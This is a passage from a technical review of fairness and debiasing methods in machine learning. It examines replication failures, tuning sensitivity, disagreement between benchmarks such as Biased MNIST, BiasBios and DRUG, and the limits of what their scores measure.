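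The weighting had a much clearer effect on ordinary MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing pictures. These datasets have no separate sensitive attribute, so the measure is EER disparity, which compares classes. It fell from 0.051 to 0.032 on MNIST and from 0.092 to 0.039 on Fashion-MNIST. Both drops are far larger than the variation between runs, and accuracy rose by more than a point on both datasets. These results are good evidence that FSW reduces uneven forgetting between classes, but there is little evidence that its weights reduce disparities by colour or gender.

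Most of FSW's lead must then come from other parts of the system. On Biased MNIST, its EO disparity is 0.021 lower than WA's, and training with equal weights achieves 0.014 of that reduction. On DRUG, equal weights achieve 0.034 of the 0.037 lead over CLAD. One possible source is the balanced replay buffer, since both accuracy and fairness improved on Biased MNIST when Park, Kim and Whang increased it from 16 to 128 examples per group. Another is a setting, τ, that can give the stored examples up to ten times their normal influence on each update. Running WA and CLAD with the same balanced buffer and the same choice of τ would show how much of the lead remains.

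### Why FaIRL has two very different scores

A method can do badly in someone else's comparison because it does not work or because the new implementation does not suit it. FaIRL's scores differ so much between papers that the implementation needs checking as a possible cause. The table gives average accuracy over the training stages and includes iCaRL for comparison because both papers tested it.

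| Method and dataset | Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi | Park, Kim and Whang |
|---|---|---|
| FaIRL, biographies | 97.5% | 40.0% |
| iCaRL, biographies | 99.1% | 82.9% |
| FaIRL, Biased MNIST at ρ = 0.95 | 75.7% | 41.1% |
| iCaRL, Biased MNIST at ρ = 0.95 | 69.9% | 80.2% |

On biographies, iCaRL's accuracy is 16 points lower in the later paper, so the task was probably harder there. FaIRL's accuracy is more than 57 points lower, so about 40 points of its drop remain unexplained. On Biased MNIST, iCaRL scores 10 points higher in the later paper, while FaIRL scores 35 points lower. The test set cannot explain FaIRL's drop, because the later test set contains more aligned images, which should make it easier for any network that uses colour.

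Besides limited tuning and unstable training, Park, Kim and Whang point to the underlying network as a cause. They used the same network for every method. It differed from the one in FaIRL's original set-up, and FaIRL's original settings worked much worse with it.

The two papers differ in other ways too:

| | Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi | Park, Kim and Whang |
|---|---|---|
| Network for digits | two convolutional layers, then fully connected ones | two fully connected layers |
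| Network for biographies | BERT with two added layers | BERT |
| Optimiser | Adam | stochastic gradient descent with momentum |
| Passes through each stage's data | 2 | 15 for digits, 10 for biographies |
| Stored examples per class | 20 | 64 |
| Colour groups | ten colours | assigned colour or any other |
| Occupations | 28 in six stages | 25 in five stages |
| Measuring accuracy | separate network trained on the representations | one output layer shared by all stages |

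The number of stored examples is an unlikely cause, since Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi found that FaIRL's average accuracy on Biased MNIST hardly changed when it stored as few as five per class. The change of network is a more plausible cause for digits than for biographies, because both papers use BERT, a pretrained language model, for biographies.

How the colour groups are defined could matter more. With ten colour groups, FaIRL's adversarial training hides the colour itself. If Park, Kim and Whang gave FaIRL their two groups, it learned to hide only whether a digit had its assigned colour, and the representation could still reveal the colour.

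The two ways of measuring accuracy also measure different things. A shared output layer can stop recognising an old class even when the representations still separate it from the others. A new network trained on those representations can still recognise the class.

Running FaIRL's published code unchanged, and then changing one of these details at a time, would show which changes lower its accuracy. Until someone does this, the low scores should not count as evidence that FSW is a better method.

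### How the choice of settings can hide failure

Most debiasing methods have settings that someone has to choose, usually by training several versions and keeping the one that does best on a validation set. Shrestha and colleagues tested how much the result depends on the mix of groups in that set. They scored candidates with a weighted accuracy:

Acc(α) = Σ p_gᵅ × Acc_g / Σ p_gᵅ

where p_g is group g's share of the training data and Acc_g is accuracy on that group. At α = 1 this is ordinary accuracy on data like the training set. At α = 0 every group counts equally, which gives unbiased accuracy. Values above 1 favour common groups even more, and negative values favour rare ones.

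Suppose one group makes up 99% of the data and another makes up 1%. Version A of a method classifies 95% of the common group and 40% of the rare group correctly, while version B classifies 90% and 80% correctly. At α = 1, A scores 94.5% and B scores 89.9%, so a researcher would choose A. At α = 0, A scores 67.5% and B scores 85%, so the researcher would choose B. Changing α from 1 to 0 therefore doubles the method's reported accuracy on the rare group.

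For each method, Shrestha and colleagues trained nine versions, combining three learning rates with three strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large parameters). They selected versions at seven values of α from −1 to 2. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair, blond men made up 0.86% of the training images. Accuracy on this group varied most with α for Group DRO, RUBi and a simple reweighting method, and least for LNL and IRMv1, two other debiasing methods, neither of which improved on plain training.

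On a seven-cue version of Biased MNIST, every method worked best with the same learning rate and weight decay, but even with those values, most scored below plain training. Other values lowered accuracy on both common and rare groups. Poor tuning on this dataset could therefore make any method, including the baseline, look bad.

The published results for LfF also failed to replicate. The method has a setting, γ, that controls how strongly its helper network relies on the misleading cue. With the default γ of 0.7, LfF was 86% accurate on the rarest group but did poorly on the others. A value of 0.1 gave the best unbiased accuracy. The original paper did not explain how to choose γ, and a user without an unbiased validation set would have no good way to find the better value.

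On the original Biased MNIST, a biased validation set cannot identify the better model, because plain training and ReBias both score 100% on the biased test even when they do badly on the unbiased one. Any successful tuning therefore has to use information from unbiased data. But tuning on the test distribution can favour a method that exploits the bias in reverse, as LearnedMixin apparently did.

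In a fair comparison, researchers state which data and which score they used to choose settings, and they give every method a similar number of attempts. Park, Kim and Whang list four values of FSW's step size, three of λ and four of τ, or up to 48 combinations for each learning rate. They chose among these by cross-validation, which is much safer than using the test set. If someone chose the best of 48 equally good versions on the same 566 people used for the final DRUG score, chance alone could make the chosen version's EO disparity look up to about 0.03 too low.

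### What happened when others reran ReBias

Rerunning published code is a good way to check whether a result depends on one lucky set of runs. *RC2020 Report* (Chakraborty and Das, 2021) did this for ReBias, with three runs per setting. The table compares its unbiased accuracies on Biased MNIST with those of Bahng and colleagues.

| ρ | Plain training, original | Plain training, rerun | RUBi, original | RUBi, rerun | ReBias, original | ReBias, rerun |
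|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 89.1% | 88.1% | 93.6% | 84.4% | 88.1% | 87.6% |
| 0.995 | 72.1% | 73.0% | 90.4% | 65.8% | 76.0% | 75.8% |
| 0.997 | 33.4% | 48.6% | 43.0% | 35.5% | 64.2% | 62.0% |
| 0.999 | 10.4% | 10.2% | 13.7% | 10.4% | 22.7% | 21.1% |

Chakraborty and Das write that they reproduced the results to within 1%. Their ReBias scores came close to that, differing from the originals by at most 2.2 points. But plain training scored 15 points higher than in the original results at ρ = 0.997, which halved ReBias's advantage there. RUBi scored almost 25 points lower at ρ = 0.995 and lost its lead, as it did in the later comparison by Sarridis and colleagues. The rerun therefore supports the original scores for ReBias but not the original ranking of the methods.

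At weaker correlations, plain training was slightly better than ReBias at every ρ tested from 0.85 to 0.99. At ρ = 0.95, the value used in the staged experiments on FSW, plain training scored 96.9% on the unbiased test, which implies a gap of only about 3.5 points between aligned and conflicting images. Joint training in the FSW experiments had a much larger gap at the same ρ. Its network had no convolutional layers and trained for fewer passes, so a large part of that gap may come from the network and its training.

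The rerun also confirms that the biased test set consists almost entirely of aligned images, even at lower values of ρ. At ρ = 0.85, the network with one-pixel filters scored 99.8% on it, far above the roughly 85% expected if 15% of the images had the wrong colour.

The replication failed on 9-Class ImageNet, a set of photographs that Bahng and colleagues used to test whether ReBias reduces reliance on texture. They reported an unbiased accuracy of 90.5% for ReBias and 88.8% for plain training. In the rerun, ReBias's gradients grew out of control after the first pass through the data, and its accuracy was 0%.

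The most likely cause is batch size. Chakraborty and Das had less graphics memory and used batches of 16 images instead of 128. ReBias estimates the dependence between its two networks by comparing pairs of images within a batch, and a batch of 16 has only 120 pairs, compared with 8,128 in a batch of 128. Adding up the gradients from eight small batches, a common way to imitate a large one, still gives only 960 pairs, and it did not solve the problem. Changing the optimiser, the learning rate and the settings of the dependence measure did not help either. ReBias's developers confirmed that the method needs large batches.

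The rerun's evaluation may also have had a fault. The texture-biased network scored 79.9% on the validation images but 0% for unbiased accuracy, which averages results on the same images after grouping them by texture. The two figures can hardly both be right. Plain training scored 5.9% on a set of difficult photographs, compared with 24.9% originally. The failure is good evidence that ReBias is hard to run on small hardware, but weak evidence that its original ImageNet result was wrong.

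### Evidence from thousands of runs

Larger comparisons can show how often differences of this kind arise by chance. In *FFB*, Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) ran 45,079 experiments with fairness methods that change how a model trains. Their Fair Fairness Benchmark uses the same data preparation for every method. It also measures how much plain training varies over ten trials with different data splits and seeds, though not on Biased MNIST, DRUG or BiasBios. The table gives these results by gender for four of its datasets, with standard deviations. The last column scores violations of equalized odds, in percentage points.

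| Dataset | People | Accuracy | Equalized-odds score |
|---|---|---|---|
| German (credit risk) | 1,000 | 75.4 ± 2.0 | 14.5 ± 11.6 |
| Adult (income) | 45,222 | 85.4 ± 0.3 | 14.2 ± 3.1 |
| ACS-I (income) | 195,665 | 82.3 ± 0.1 | 3.4 ± 0.6 |
| KDDCensus (income) | 292,550 | 94.9 ± 0.5 | 15.0 ± 7.1 |

Fairness varied much more than accuracy on all four datasets. On German, the standard deviation was 80% of the average score, so a method could appear to remove most of the disparity just because its test set was favourable. Han and colleagues advise against using German to assess fairness. DRUG has more people than German but divides them into 12 groups instead of four, so its groups average 157 people, compared with 250 in German. KDDCensus is the largest of the four, but its scores were also unstable, which suggests that chance in training can matter as much as the size of the test set.

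Han and colleagues found that the accuracies reported for Adult in earlier papers differed by as much as 17 points, which they attribute to inconsistent preparation and splitting of the data. A difference this large could easily hide the effect of a debiasing method if a researcher copied the baseline from another paper instead of rerunning it.

The results for adversarial methods are relevant to FaIRL. AdvDebias produced scattered combinations of accuracy and fairness, and changing its main setting did not reliably trade one for the other. This makes the instability that Park, Kim and Whang describe more believable. But LAFTR, which is also adversarial, had the most stable fairness of all the methods during training, so adversarial training is not always unstable. Penalising statistical dependence with HSIC, the measure that ReBias uses, gave the best overall trade-off, although it worked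 less well on images than on tabular data.

All these experiments have two classes and two groups, so they cannot show which method would do best on 25 occupations. However, the test of plain training would be easy to repeat on DRUG, because the table is small enough to train on ten splits with several seeds each. This would show how much of the variation comes from the split and how much from training.

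## Judging whether a ranking holds beyond the benchmark

A method that clearly wins on one benchmark may lose on another. Shrestha and colleagues compared plain training with seven debiasing methods on three datasets. Every method used the same procedure for choosing settings and, within each dataset, the same network. They used their own version of Biased MNIST, which has seven cues. GQA is a set of questions about photographs, and some answers are much more common than others. The table gives unbiased accuracies.

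| Method | Cue labels in training | CelebA | Biased MNIST, seven cues | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | no | 80.3% | 42.0% | 44.8% |
| Spectral decoupling | no | 88.6% | 41.3% | 46.9% |
| Learning from Failure (LfF) | no | 77.8% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| Group DRO | yes | 88.5% | 27.2% | 26.4% |
| Group upweighting | yes | 87.4% | 30.1% | 30.0% |
| RUBi | yes | 87.2% | 38.9% | 24.1% |
| IRMv1 | yes | 79.8% | 38.7% | 39.3% |
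| LNL | yes | 79.2% | 40.6% | 28.6% |

Group DRO is within 0.1 points of first place on CelebA but last on Biased MNIST, almost 15 points below plain training. LfF is last on CelebA and first on Biased MNIST. The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.48, on a scale from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (same order). With only eight rows, chance is a plausible explanation for any correlation between about −0.74 and 0.74, so the table does not establish that success on one dataset predicts failure on the other. Shrestha and colleagues also ran CelebA and GQA only once, so LfF's 2.5-point deficit on CelebA could be noise. Group DRO's 15-point deficit on Biased MNIST is much less likely to be noise because it is larger and averaged over three seeds.

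The main reason for that deficit is probably that Biased MNIST has several cues. For each method that uses cue labels, Shrestha and colleagues supplied labels for one cue at a time and averaged the results over the seven cues. Group DRO, RUBi and group upweighting relied less on the labeled cue but still relied heavily on the other six. On CelebA, the tester labels and scores only one cue, gender, so a method only has to handle that one.

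All five methods that use cue labels scored below plain training, no matter how many cues were labelled, and Group DRO, RUBi and IRMv1 got worse as more cues were labelled. Each extra labelled cue multiplies the number of groups by ten, so with all seven labelled, nearly every group is empty. CelebA, by contrast, has four groups, and the smallest, blond men, has about 1,400 training images.

The choice of groups can also reverse a ranking within one dataset. On GQA, Group DRO scored 46.9% with two groups (common and rare answers), matching the best score in the table. It scored 10.8% with 115 groups, 28.6% with 1,833 and 19.4% with 133,328. The table reports the average of these four results, 26.4%. The number of groups doesn't fully explain the differences, since 115 groups gave a worse result than 133,328.

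Results on the original Biased MNIST, which has a single cue, would have been a misleading guide to performance with several cues. Group DRO beat plain training at every ρ in the later comparisons on that dataset. Like Group DRO, FSW depends on labelled groups. Park, Kim and Whang tested it with one sensitive attribute per dataset, so its scores are little guide to how it would perform with several cues.

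### Changing the imbalance within one dataset

Two datasets differ in many ways at once, which makes a reversal hard to explain. Han, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness*, kept the dataset fixed and changed its mix of classes and groups. They resampled the training data so that each group's share was

new share = (1 − α) × original share + α × balanced share

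The data keep their original mix at α = 0, are balanced at α = 1, and have the reverse imbalance at α = 2. Women are 90% of nurses in the original biographies, so they would be 50% at α = 1 and 10% at α = 2. One version changes only the gender balance within each occupation, while the other also changes the sizes of the occupations. The test set stays the same throughout.

Han, Shen and colleagues tested eight debiasing methods and found no single best one. In the first task, classifiers labeled tweets as happy or sad, and the tweets were grouped by whether they were in Standard American or African American English. Most methods did about equally well when happy and sad tweets were equally common. When one mood was much more common, the best two methods were reweighting and a penalty on differences between each group's loss and the overall loss.

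On BiasBios, the same penalty did best when both occupations and genders were unbalanced, but adversarial training produced the smallest gaps when only the gender balance changed. This is another reason not to conclude from FaIRL's low scores that adversarial training cannot work on BiasBios.

The third task was to predict how positive a Facebook post was, on a numerical scale, with the writer's gender as the sensitive attribute. Iterative nullspace projection, one of the less robust methods on the other two tasks, came first. Han, Shen and colleagues ranked methods by their distance from a perfect result:

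distance = √((100 − performance)² + (100 − fairness)²)

Nullspace projection reduced this distance from 39.5 to 31.7, mostly by raising performance from 63.4 to 70.5. It also raised fairness from 85.2 to 88.5, while six other methods scored between 84.7 and 85.8, about the same as plain training. Han, Shen and colleagues conclude that existing methods can substantially improve fairness on this task, but their table supports this for only one method.

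Some methods stopped working when groups became very small. Downsampling, which discards examples until the groups are equal in size, leaves no data if one group is empty. FairBatch, which changes how often it samples each group during training, crashed on BiasBios at α = 1.75 and α = 2.

A ranking on the original BiasBios covers only one level of imbalance. Running FSW and the competing methods at several values of α on BiasBios and several values of ρ on Biased MNIST would show whether their ranking is stable, without requiring new data.

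### How far benchmarks agree

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun's *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) looked for disagreement on a larger scale, first by comparing published worst-group accuracies for 22 methods. Waterbirds is a set of bird pictures in which waterbirds usually appear against water, and NICO++ is a set of objects photographed in different settings. The best method on Waterbirds was second-worst on NICO++, and scores on the two benchmarks were negatively correlated. The methods' scores were about equally spread out on both, so the disagreement did not arise because one benchmark had become too easy to distinguish the methods.

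Bell and colleagues propose three criteria for a useful benchmark:

- Plain training should do much worse on some groups than on others.
- Different methods should get different scores.
- The benchmark should rank methods much as similar benchmarks do, and less like dissimilar ones. This is convergent validity.

The third criterion requires a measure of similarity. Bell and colleagues train one model in the ordinary way and another with each example weighted by the inverse of its group's size. They then compare how well the two models predict the labels of the worst group:

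K = log (likelihood under the reweighted model / likelihood under the plain model)

A high K means that the spurious cue accounts for much of the task's difficulty. The table gives results for six of the eleven benchmarks. The two spreads are standard deviations in percentage points, and a higher value in the last column means better convergent validity.

| Benchmark | K | Spread across groups, plain training | Spread across methods | Convergent validity |
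|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG (objects) | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

Coloured MNIST produces the largest differences between groups of all eleven benchmarks and separates methods very well. Its convergent validity is only moderate, so a method's large lead on it is weaker evidence about other datasets than the size of the lead suggests.

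Bell and colleagues also tested choosing a method for a new dataset by calculating the dataset's K, finding the benchmark with the closest K, and using the method that performed best there. This approach was best or tied for best on five of eight datasets, but on average it gained only about 0.35 points over using the method with the best average across all benchmarks.

Its worst failure was on MetaShift, for which Coloured MNIST was the closest match. The method that won on the coloured digits scored 72.3% on MetaShift's photographs, while resampling, which had the best average over the valid benchmarks, scored 80.0%. This is a single case, but it is the most direct test here of using coloured digits to choose a method for photographs. K also depends on the type of network, so it cannot be used to find which image benchmark BiasBios most resembles.

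Some of the disagreement may be noise. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains only a network's last layer on balanced data, came first on Waterbirds in the published results, but LISA came first when Bell and colleagues ran the methods themselves. Bell and colleagues also count Group DRO among the methods that do consistently well. This doesn't necessarily contradict Shrestha and colleagues, because none of the eleven benchmarks has seven planted cues.

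Mehta reports much more agreement, with the same order on all six of his datasets: DFR, Group DRO, Just Train Twice, then plain training. However, he compares only these four methods, and his theory assumes two classes. He also reports that methods trained on one dataset work almost as well on another without retraining, for example from CelebA to Adult. As described, this is impossible, because a network trained on photographs cannot take census records as input. Bell and colleagues' results are better evidence because they cover more methods and include the reversals users need to know about.

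More recent studies apply similar checks to language models. *BenchBrowser* (2026) finds that some benchmarks meant to test the same skill rank models in opposite orders. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examines whether 56 benchmarks give similar results when they test the same thing (convergent validity) and different results when they test different things (discriminant validity).

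*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) shows how a correlation across too few systems can mislead. Two measures of AI agents' safety had a rank correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. The correlation of −0.48 across Shrestha and colleagues' eight methods should be treated with the same caution.

### Pretrained models and BiasBios

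Many classifiers are now made by fine-tuning a model that was pretrained on a large body of text or images. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested how much pretraining changes results on scrubbed BiasBios by comparing a fine-tuned RoBERTa with the same network trained from random starting weights. Pretraining raised accuracy from 80.4% to 86.3%, but the relative recognition rates of women and men across occupations were similar in both models, with a correlation of 0.93. The disparities in the network trained from scratch therefore largely predicted those in the pretrained one.

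The effects of debiasing carried over less well. When Steed and colleagues rebalanced the biographies by discarding some of those with the more common pronoun in each occupation, the pretrained model's disparities hardly changed. Both here and in toxic comment detection, changing the fine-tuning data sometimes reduced bias, but only in models without pretraining. Removing gender from RoBERTa's word representations before fine-tuning did not help either, and the model still recognised male surgeons about 1.3 times as often as female ones.

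Steed and colleagues attribute most of the disparity to the fine-tuning data, but that can't explain disparity in a model prompted without fine-tuning. *How far can bias go?* (2024) traces associations between gender and occupation from pretraining text to a model's answers, and finds that the model amplifies them.

A model may also have seen the test biographies during pretraining, because they come from Common Crawl. This is less likely for BERT, the model that Park, Kim and Whang use, which was trained on Wikipedia and a collection of books, than for later models trained on large parts of the web. None of the studies below measured the overlap for BiasBios, but they show how to measure it and how much it might matter.

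*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) counts exact copies of other benchmarks' test examples in C4, a training corpus made from Common Crawl. *Gaperon* (2025) searches for benchmark questions in an index of training text. Either approach would work for the biographies in BiasBios if the training text is public. If it is not, a tester can use the Min-K% method, which looks for text that a model predicts unusually well. *Do LLMs Align Human Values Regarding Social Biases?* (2025) applied this method to four other bias datasets and found no sign that the models had trained on them. That result is little evidence about BiasBios, because its biographies were on the web before the dataset was built.

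Pretraining a model on unlabeled test texts may do little harm to an evaluation. In *Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data*, Dubey (2024) gave BERT and GPT-2 extra pretraining on either the test texts or other texts from the same source, then fine-tuned them. Over 25 classification tasks, the extra pretraining raised average accuracy by 2.2 to 6.3 points, depending on the setting. Using the test texts instead of the other texts changed the average by less than half a point in every setting. A similar experiment with the larger Mistral 7B, which Dubey prompted without fine-tuning it for classification, also found no benefit from using the test texts.

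BiasBios is harder to judge because a model that has memorised the original web page has also seen the occupation. *Gaperon* found that adding complete test sets late in training raised scores substantially, though its developers think such heavy leakage is unlikely in practice.

Leakage affects comparisons between methods less than it affects individual scores. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) argues that leakage can make a model look less biased but is unlikely to cause a consistent difference between two ways of testing it. By the same reasoning, if two debiasing methods start from the same pretrained model, both benefit from whatever it memorised. The safest test would use new biographies. Microsoft's code could collect them from Common Crawl snapshots made after the model's training data was collected, leaving out any biography that also appears in older snapshots.

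### Coloured digits and large pretrained models

A small network's failure on coloured digits predicts something about a large pretrained model only if someone fine-tunes that model on biased data.

If they do, the same failure is likely. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, tinted ImageNet photographs so that the tint predicted the label in training but not in testing. They compared two fine-tuned pretrained models with a network trained from scratch. At the same accuracy on ordinary test images, the pretrained models did hardly any better than the network trained from scratch when the tint no longer predicted the label. They did much better than it on unseen tints and upside-down photographs.

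Cohen-Wang and colleagues explain the difference with a simple linear classifier. They prove that training moves its weights to

final weights = part fixed by the training data + part of the starting weights that the data never affect

Pretraining changes only the starting weights, so it can matter only for inputs that vary in ways the training data does not. At ρ = 0.99, nearly every pairing of digit and colour appears in the Biased MNIST training set, so pretraining should do little to stop a network from relying on colour. At ρ = 0.999, at least 30 pairings are missing, so pretraining might help more. The proof does not cover deep networks, but this prediction would be easy to test.

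Pretraining can still reduce the number of examples needed to debias a model. A pretrained model fine-tuned on the full CelebA dataset relied on gender. Cohen-Wang and colleagues made a set of 64 images, all of women, and edited the hair colour in half of them so that nothing else predicted it. A pretrained model fine-tuned on these images was accurate and depended much less on gender. Networks trained from scratch needed many more examples to reach a similar accuracy.

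Biased MNIST as designed can't test a model that hasn't been fine-tuned on it, because that model has never learned that sevens usually have a certain background. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, make this point about planted correlations in general, and look instead for cues that models picked up in pretraining. They started from questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly and found 124 misleading cues, such as an umbrella that made a sunny scene seem rainy, then generated new pictures containing each cue.

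Fifteen models scored between 23% and 51% on these pictures, compared with 64% to 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources. Guessing would score 41%. The scores are low partly because Yang and colleagues kept only cues that had misled at least one of three models. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which they did not use to select cues, scored only 37%, compared with 79% on ordinary questions. This is good evidence that large models of early 2025 relied on misleading cues. It is weaker evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

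Colour can mislead some pretrained models too. Ide, Yamada and colleagues (2026) found in *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad* that colouring words in a picture of a short text strongly changed how positive one open model judged the text to be, but hardly affected another. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) describes a model that gave the background colour when asked for the colour of a digit 9. Its answer changed when the background was recoloured but not when the digit was. This differs from the error that Biased MNIST measures, because the model got the colour wrong rather than the digit.

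### What the scores stand for

A benchmark's name can suggest a real harm that its scores do not measure. *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024) argues that lessons from BiasBios can directly affect real life, where gender bias in job recommendations has serious consequences. Steed and colleagues are more careful, saying that low recognition of female surgeons could reduce their callbacks if an employer used the classifier.

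That "if" requires the employer to search for candidates by predicted occupation, have no better source such as a professional register, and not notice the people the classifier missed. Also, an employer choosing between surgeons already knows that they are surgeons and wants to know who would do the job best. A system could rank women lower at that stage even if its classifier had no gap on BiasBios, and a large gap would do no harm if nobody used the classifier's output. Evidence about hiring would have to come from outcomes such as who gets an interview.

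The groups in Biased MNIST are combinations of digit and background colour, so misclassifying them harms nobody. A classifier can also ignore the colour without losing useful information, because colour is never relevant to the digit. With gender, a method may have to distinguish stereotypes from words that describe a person's work, and success on coloured digits is no evidence that it can do this.

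The labels in DRUG are survey answers, not decisions about people, and better scores might not benefit the respondents. A classifier that could infer recent cannabis use from age, education and personality would threaten people's privacy, and making it equally accurate for women and men would expose both groups equally to that threat.

All three benchmarks also treat the label as correct, but in real decisions the label may be unfair. In *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers*, Inácio, Kokkinogenis and colleagues (2025) simulated loan applications with deliberately unfair labels. They multiplied one group's scores by 1 + β and the other's by 1 − β before deciding who qualified. A classifier that reproduced these decisions perfectly would have an EO disparity of zero, even though the decisions are unfair.

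The simulation also gives some evidence on whether rankings hold when the training method changes. Inácio and colleagues trained classifiers either on all the data at once or on small batches as they arrived, in 16 scenarios with different amounts of planted bias. A constraint that equalised error rates had the best predictive performance in 14 scenarios when classifiers were trained on all the data at once, but in none with batches. One that equalised approval rates was fairest in all 16 scenarios without batches and in 15 with them. The fairness ranking was therefore much more stable, but one of the two measures in the fairness score was the difference in approval rates, which the second constraint directly targets. The two set-ups also used different kinds of classifier, which may explain part of the change in performance.

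A disparity may also have little to do with spurious correlation. Bell and colleagues calculated K for Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs from around the world. Image classifiers do worse on the photographs from non-Western countries, but K was low, so methods designed to remove spurious cues may be the wrong way to reduce that disparity.

### Whether controlled tests can refute a claim

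Defenders of artificial benchmarks can reply that these benchmarks were never meant to measure real harm. A controlled test isolates one mechanism, and a method that fails in simple conditions probably does not work as claimed. Shrestha and colleagues recommend using both realistic datasets and datasets in which the tester controls the number and strength of the cues.

The evidence supports part of this defence. Shrestha and colleagues planted seven misleading cues, so they could label all of them. Even with those labels, Group DRO did worse than plain training, which counts against the claim that labels for every cue would let it remove them all. Nobody could run this test on CelebA, where the full list of cues is unknown.

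Researchers can also use controlled data to test tools for finding bias. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that searches a trained network for features the network relies on when it makes mistakes. On coloured digits, the tool identified colour as such a feature in networks trained on biased data and reported no bias in networks trained on unbiased data. The second result requires a network known to be free of the bias, which is hard to obtain with real data.

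But a failed test refutes a method only if the tester ran the method properly. ReBias collapsed on ImageNet when the batches were too small, and FaIRL's low scores may be due to a new implementation. Failure also counts against a method mainly on Biased MNIST, because nobody planted the correlations in DRUG or BiasBios, and a failure there has many possible causes. Even on Biased MNIST, training in stages makes it hard to tell reliance on colour from forgetting.

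Success in a controlled test is much weaker evidence than failure. It shows that a method can handle one simple cue that its designers knew about, which is necessary for some uses but far from sufficient. For example, the method that did best on coloured digits did poorly on photographs of cats and dogs.

### What one attribute and two groups miss

Tests with a single sensitive attribute cannot detect a classifier's reliance on anything else. In Shrestha and colleagues' experiments, a tester who checked only the labelled cue would have concluded that Group DRO was working. Vitry and colleagues found signs of the same problem in real photographs. On Waterbirds, the features their tool flagged had an average correlation of 0.39 with the background, the known cue. On CelebA, the flagged features' average correlation with gender was only 0.16, compared with 0.12 for other features.

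One explanation is that the network relied on cues that only partly overlap with gender. Vitry and colleagues also suggest that their tool may be poor at capturing something as complex as gender. Suppressing the flagged features still raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA by up to 10.4 points, so those features evidently affected the network's decisions.

Testing two attributes separately can also miss a disparity that appears only when the attributes are combined. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and a classifier recognises 90% of the Black men and white women but 70% of the Black women and white men. Its accuracy is 80% for each gender and 80% for each race, so neither test shows a gap.

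As attributes are added, a test set soon has too few examples to test every combination. The BiasBios test set has about 34 female rappers, and dividing them by race could leave some groups with only a handful. Han, Shen and colleagues warn that the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of attributes, which also makes reweighting and resampling less suitable. For attributes such as age, a tester must choose bands, and a gap may appear or disappear depending on where the boundaries fall.

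*Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey of fairness benchmarks, recommends checking datasets as routinely as models. A tester can also easily check whether a method misses some biases by using FB-Biased-MNIST, in which both the background and the digit are coloured. The tester would give the method labels only for the background, then compare accuracy between images with the usual and unusual digit colours. This would show whether the method has merely switched to relying on digit colour.
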